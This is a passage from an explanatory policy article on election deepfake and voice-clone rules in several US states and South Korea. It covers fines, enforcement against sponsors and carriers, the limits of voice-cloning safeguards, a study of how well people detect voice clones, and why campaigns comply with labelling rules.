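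A lawsuit could cost a Montana sponsor much more than the commissioner's fine, because the depicted candidate can claim actual and punitive damages. Actual damages would be hard to prove, since the main harm is lost votes, and a candidate who won would have little to claim.

The average also hides how much a fixed fine's effect varies by sponsor. One expensive Senate ad raises the average a great deal, and most state legislative candidates never spend close to $490,000 on an ad. Montana's $500 fine is 10 percent of the budget for a $5,000 mailer, the same proportion that Colorado charges. Lockwood's videos probably cost very little, so a $10,000 fine would be a heavy punishment. A fixed fine therefore deters a legislative candidate with a mailer reasonably well but hardly deters a super PAC with a television budget. Colorado's percentage avoids that problem for paid ads, but its minimum for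 an unpaid post is only $100.

None of these figures includes bad publicity, which may hurt a campaign more than the fine if a regulator's finding makes the news before the vote. A finding in December, after the election, has no such effect. Greenwood cites a survey by the consultants' trade association in which 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said.

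### What cheaper voices change

The price of a cloned voice was never an obstacle for a campaign with half a million dollars to spend on an ad. Making Steve Kramer's fake Biden recording in 2024 cost less than two cents per call that used it. Downloadable models such as the Qwen Team's have since cut the price to almost nothing for anyone with a suitable computer.

The more important change is that fakers need less help from other people. Kramer needed a magician, who later became a witness, and the magician needed a commercial service, whose records could in principle identify a user. Cloning a voice at home with a downloaded model creates no such witness or records.

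Companies that offer cloning over the internet can put some obstacles in the way:

- They can ask the user to tick a box confirming that the speaker consented, which stops only honest people.
- They can make the user read a random sentence aloud and check that the voice matches the uploaded recording. This is a real barrier against someone who has only a clip of a governor's speech, although a clone from another program could read the sentence.
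- They can refuse to copy a list of well-known voices. Such a list might protect a president but would hardly include every county commissioner.
- They can keep records and add a watermark, so that investigators can later connect a recording with an account.

The maker of a downloadable model cannot control any of these steps once the file is on someone else's computer. If a state required every commercial service to verify consent, a determined faker would use a free model instead. The requirement could still be worthwhile, because many people who misuse a tool choose the most convenient one. But downloadable models would then be the main source of the fakes that are hardest to trace.

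Voters can't make up for this by listening carefully. In a study published in 2025, Hany Farid, the Berkeley researcher who missed the label on the Talarico video, and his colleagues Sarah Barrington and Emily Cooper tested how well people detect voice clones. When participants heard a real voice and its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The participants did not know the speakers, so a voter who has heard a governor for years might do better. But a phone line removes much of the detail that gives a clone away, and voters at home, unlike the participants, haven't been asked to judge whether a voice is real.

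People can be suspicious of AI-generated political content and still be unable to tell whether a voice on the phone is real. In a March 2026 Marist poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85 percent of Americans thought such content would spread misinformation about the midterms.

### Whom the rules reach

If making a fake leaves few traces, enforcement has to rely on tracing its delivery. A television ad needs a station and a buyer, a robocall needs a carrier, and a paid online ad needs an account with a payment method. Each of these leaves a record with someone investigators can locate.

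Registered campaigns are the easiest sponsors to reach. They file reports, name a treasurer and put their name on their ads, so nobody needed to investigate who had made Blakeman's videos. Outside groups also have to identify themselves when they buy airtime, but voters may learn little from the name. A group called Make Oklahoma Great Again spent more than $200,000 on an unlabeled television ad that showed the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. A group like that can close after the election, before a regulator has finished reviewing the complaint.

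Regulators can also pursue phone carriers, which have more reason to settle than the callers do because they need to keep their place in the phone network. Lingo, a carrier, settled with the FCC over Kramer's calls, while Kramer, an individual consultant, has said he will not pay his fine.

Unofficial supporters are harder to regulate. VanderHart mentions the videos that helped Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles in the spring, the best known of which showed Pratt as Batman. A supporter made them, not the campaign. The Batman video was obviously not real footage, but a supporter with the same skills could make a realistic fake of an opponent. A rule such as Montana's, which covers people working in an official election capacity, would probably not apply, and the campaign would benefit without having done anything that a regulator could punish.

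To enforce a disclosure rule against an anonymous account, a candidate first has to find out who runs it, usually by asking a court to order the platform to hand over its records. Those records may lead only to a throwaway email address. If the account is run from abroad, the state can still announce a fine but has little chance of collecting it. Platforms can remove the account in the meantime, though Section 230 generally prevents a state from forcing them to.

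Enforcement can come too late even when the sponsor can be identified. Investigators identified Kramer about two weeks after the primary, which was quick for an investigation but too late to help the voters who got the call. New York's expedited lawsuits are the best tool for this problem, but even a ruling within a day could only stop further broadcasts. Only the prospect of later punishment can deter a fake released on the last weekend before an election, and the 2026 record gives little reason to expect punishment.

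### South Korea's ban

South Korea's rules are much stricter than any American state's. Since January 2024, its election law has banned realistic campaign deepfakes during the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled. Outside that period, a sponsor may publish them with a notice. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (roughly $35,000).

South Korea's National Election Commission looks for violations itself. It counted 388 before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. It usually asked for the post to be removed, and criminal cases appear to have been rare by comparison.

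The ban did not stop people from making deepfakes, since the count rose more than 25-fold between the two elections. Part of the rise must come from better and cheaper tools, and part from the commission looking harder or from a presidential race attracting more attention. But a takedown within days protects later viewers whether or not anyone goes to prison, and no American regulator removed anything on that scale. The takedown count does not show how many people had already seen each post.

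An American state could not copy this system. A ban that applies even to labeled content would have to survive the scrutiny that defeated milder laws in California and Hawaii, and Section 230 is an obstacle to ordering platforms to act. The Korean ban also covers a great deal of ordinary political mockery if it looks realistic enough, which American judges would weigh heavily against a similar law. The staff seems easiest to borrow. A state election office could search for unlabeled ads by registered campaigns and write to the sponsors, without waiting for a rival to complain or ordering platforms to act.

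### The case that rules still work on campaigns

There is some evidence that disclosure rules lead sponsors to add labels they would otherwise leave off. That is a better test of the rules than whether anyone was punished, on which the 2026 record looks bad. According to Raw Story's summary, researchers could identify many of the AI ads in Wesleyan's count only because the ads ran in a state that required disclosure. The sponsors labeled those ads even though they could probably have left the labels off without getting caught. Nesbitt's campaign mocked the law but still had its fake attorney general read the notice.

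Campaigns have reasons to comply beyond avoiding a small fine. Their lawyers advise them to follow rules, the stations that sell them airtime may ask questions, and opponents can attack them for a missing notice. An anonymous faker has none of these reasons. If most voters will see far more ads from campaigns and registered groups than from anonymous accounts with no budget, a rule that reaches only campaigns and registered groups could still improve most of what voters see.

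Blakeman's park video carried a notice of its sponsor throughout but left out the notice about AI. Campaigns have lived with the sponsor rule for decades, it applies almost everywhere, and no one argues that a funny ad is exempt from it. The AI rule is new, differs from state to state and has an exception for satire that a campaign can claim for itself. Campaigns may learn to add the AI notice as they learned to add the sponsor's name, once a few cases have settled where satire ends. But they have more reason to avoid the AI notice, because it seems to make viewers think less of whoever ran the ad, while a sponsor's name does little harm.

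Political consultants apparently expect the rules to have an effect, since they would have less reason to lobby against laws they could safely ignore. Julie Sweet, who directs advocacy at their trade association, argues that a disclaimer can make an honest ad look untrustworthy. The association wants federal rules that would override state laws and require labels only on deceptive material. It may also dislike having to check 30 different rules, which is a burden even for consultants who mean to follow all of them.

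Pressures other than the law could explain some of the labels. Ken Paxton's ad of Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis disclosed its use of AI, although Texas has no label rule. Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan directors, thinks Democrats use AI less partly because they would look hypocritical using a tool they want regulated, and Talarico ran an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI". To separate the effect of the law from such motives, researchers could compare the share of ads with labels in states that require them and states that don't, for similar ads in the same weeks. Wesleyan's list could probably support that comparison, but its published totals do not break the labels down by state.
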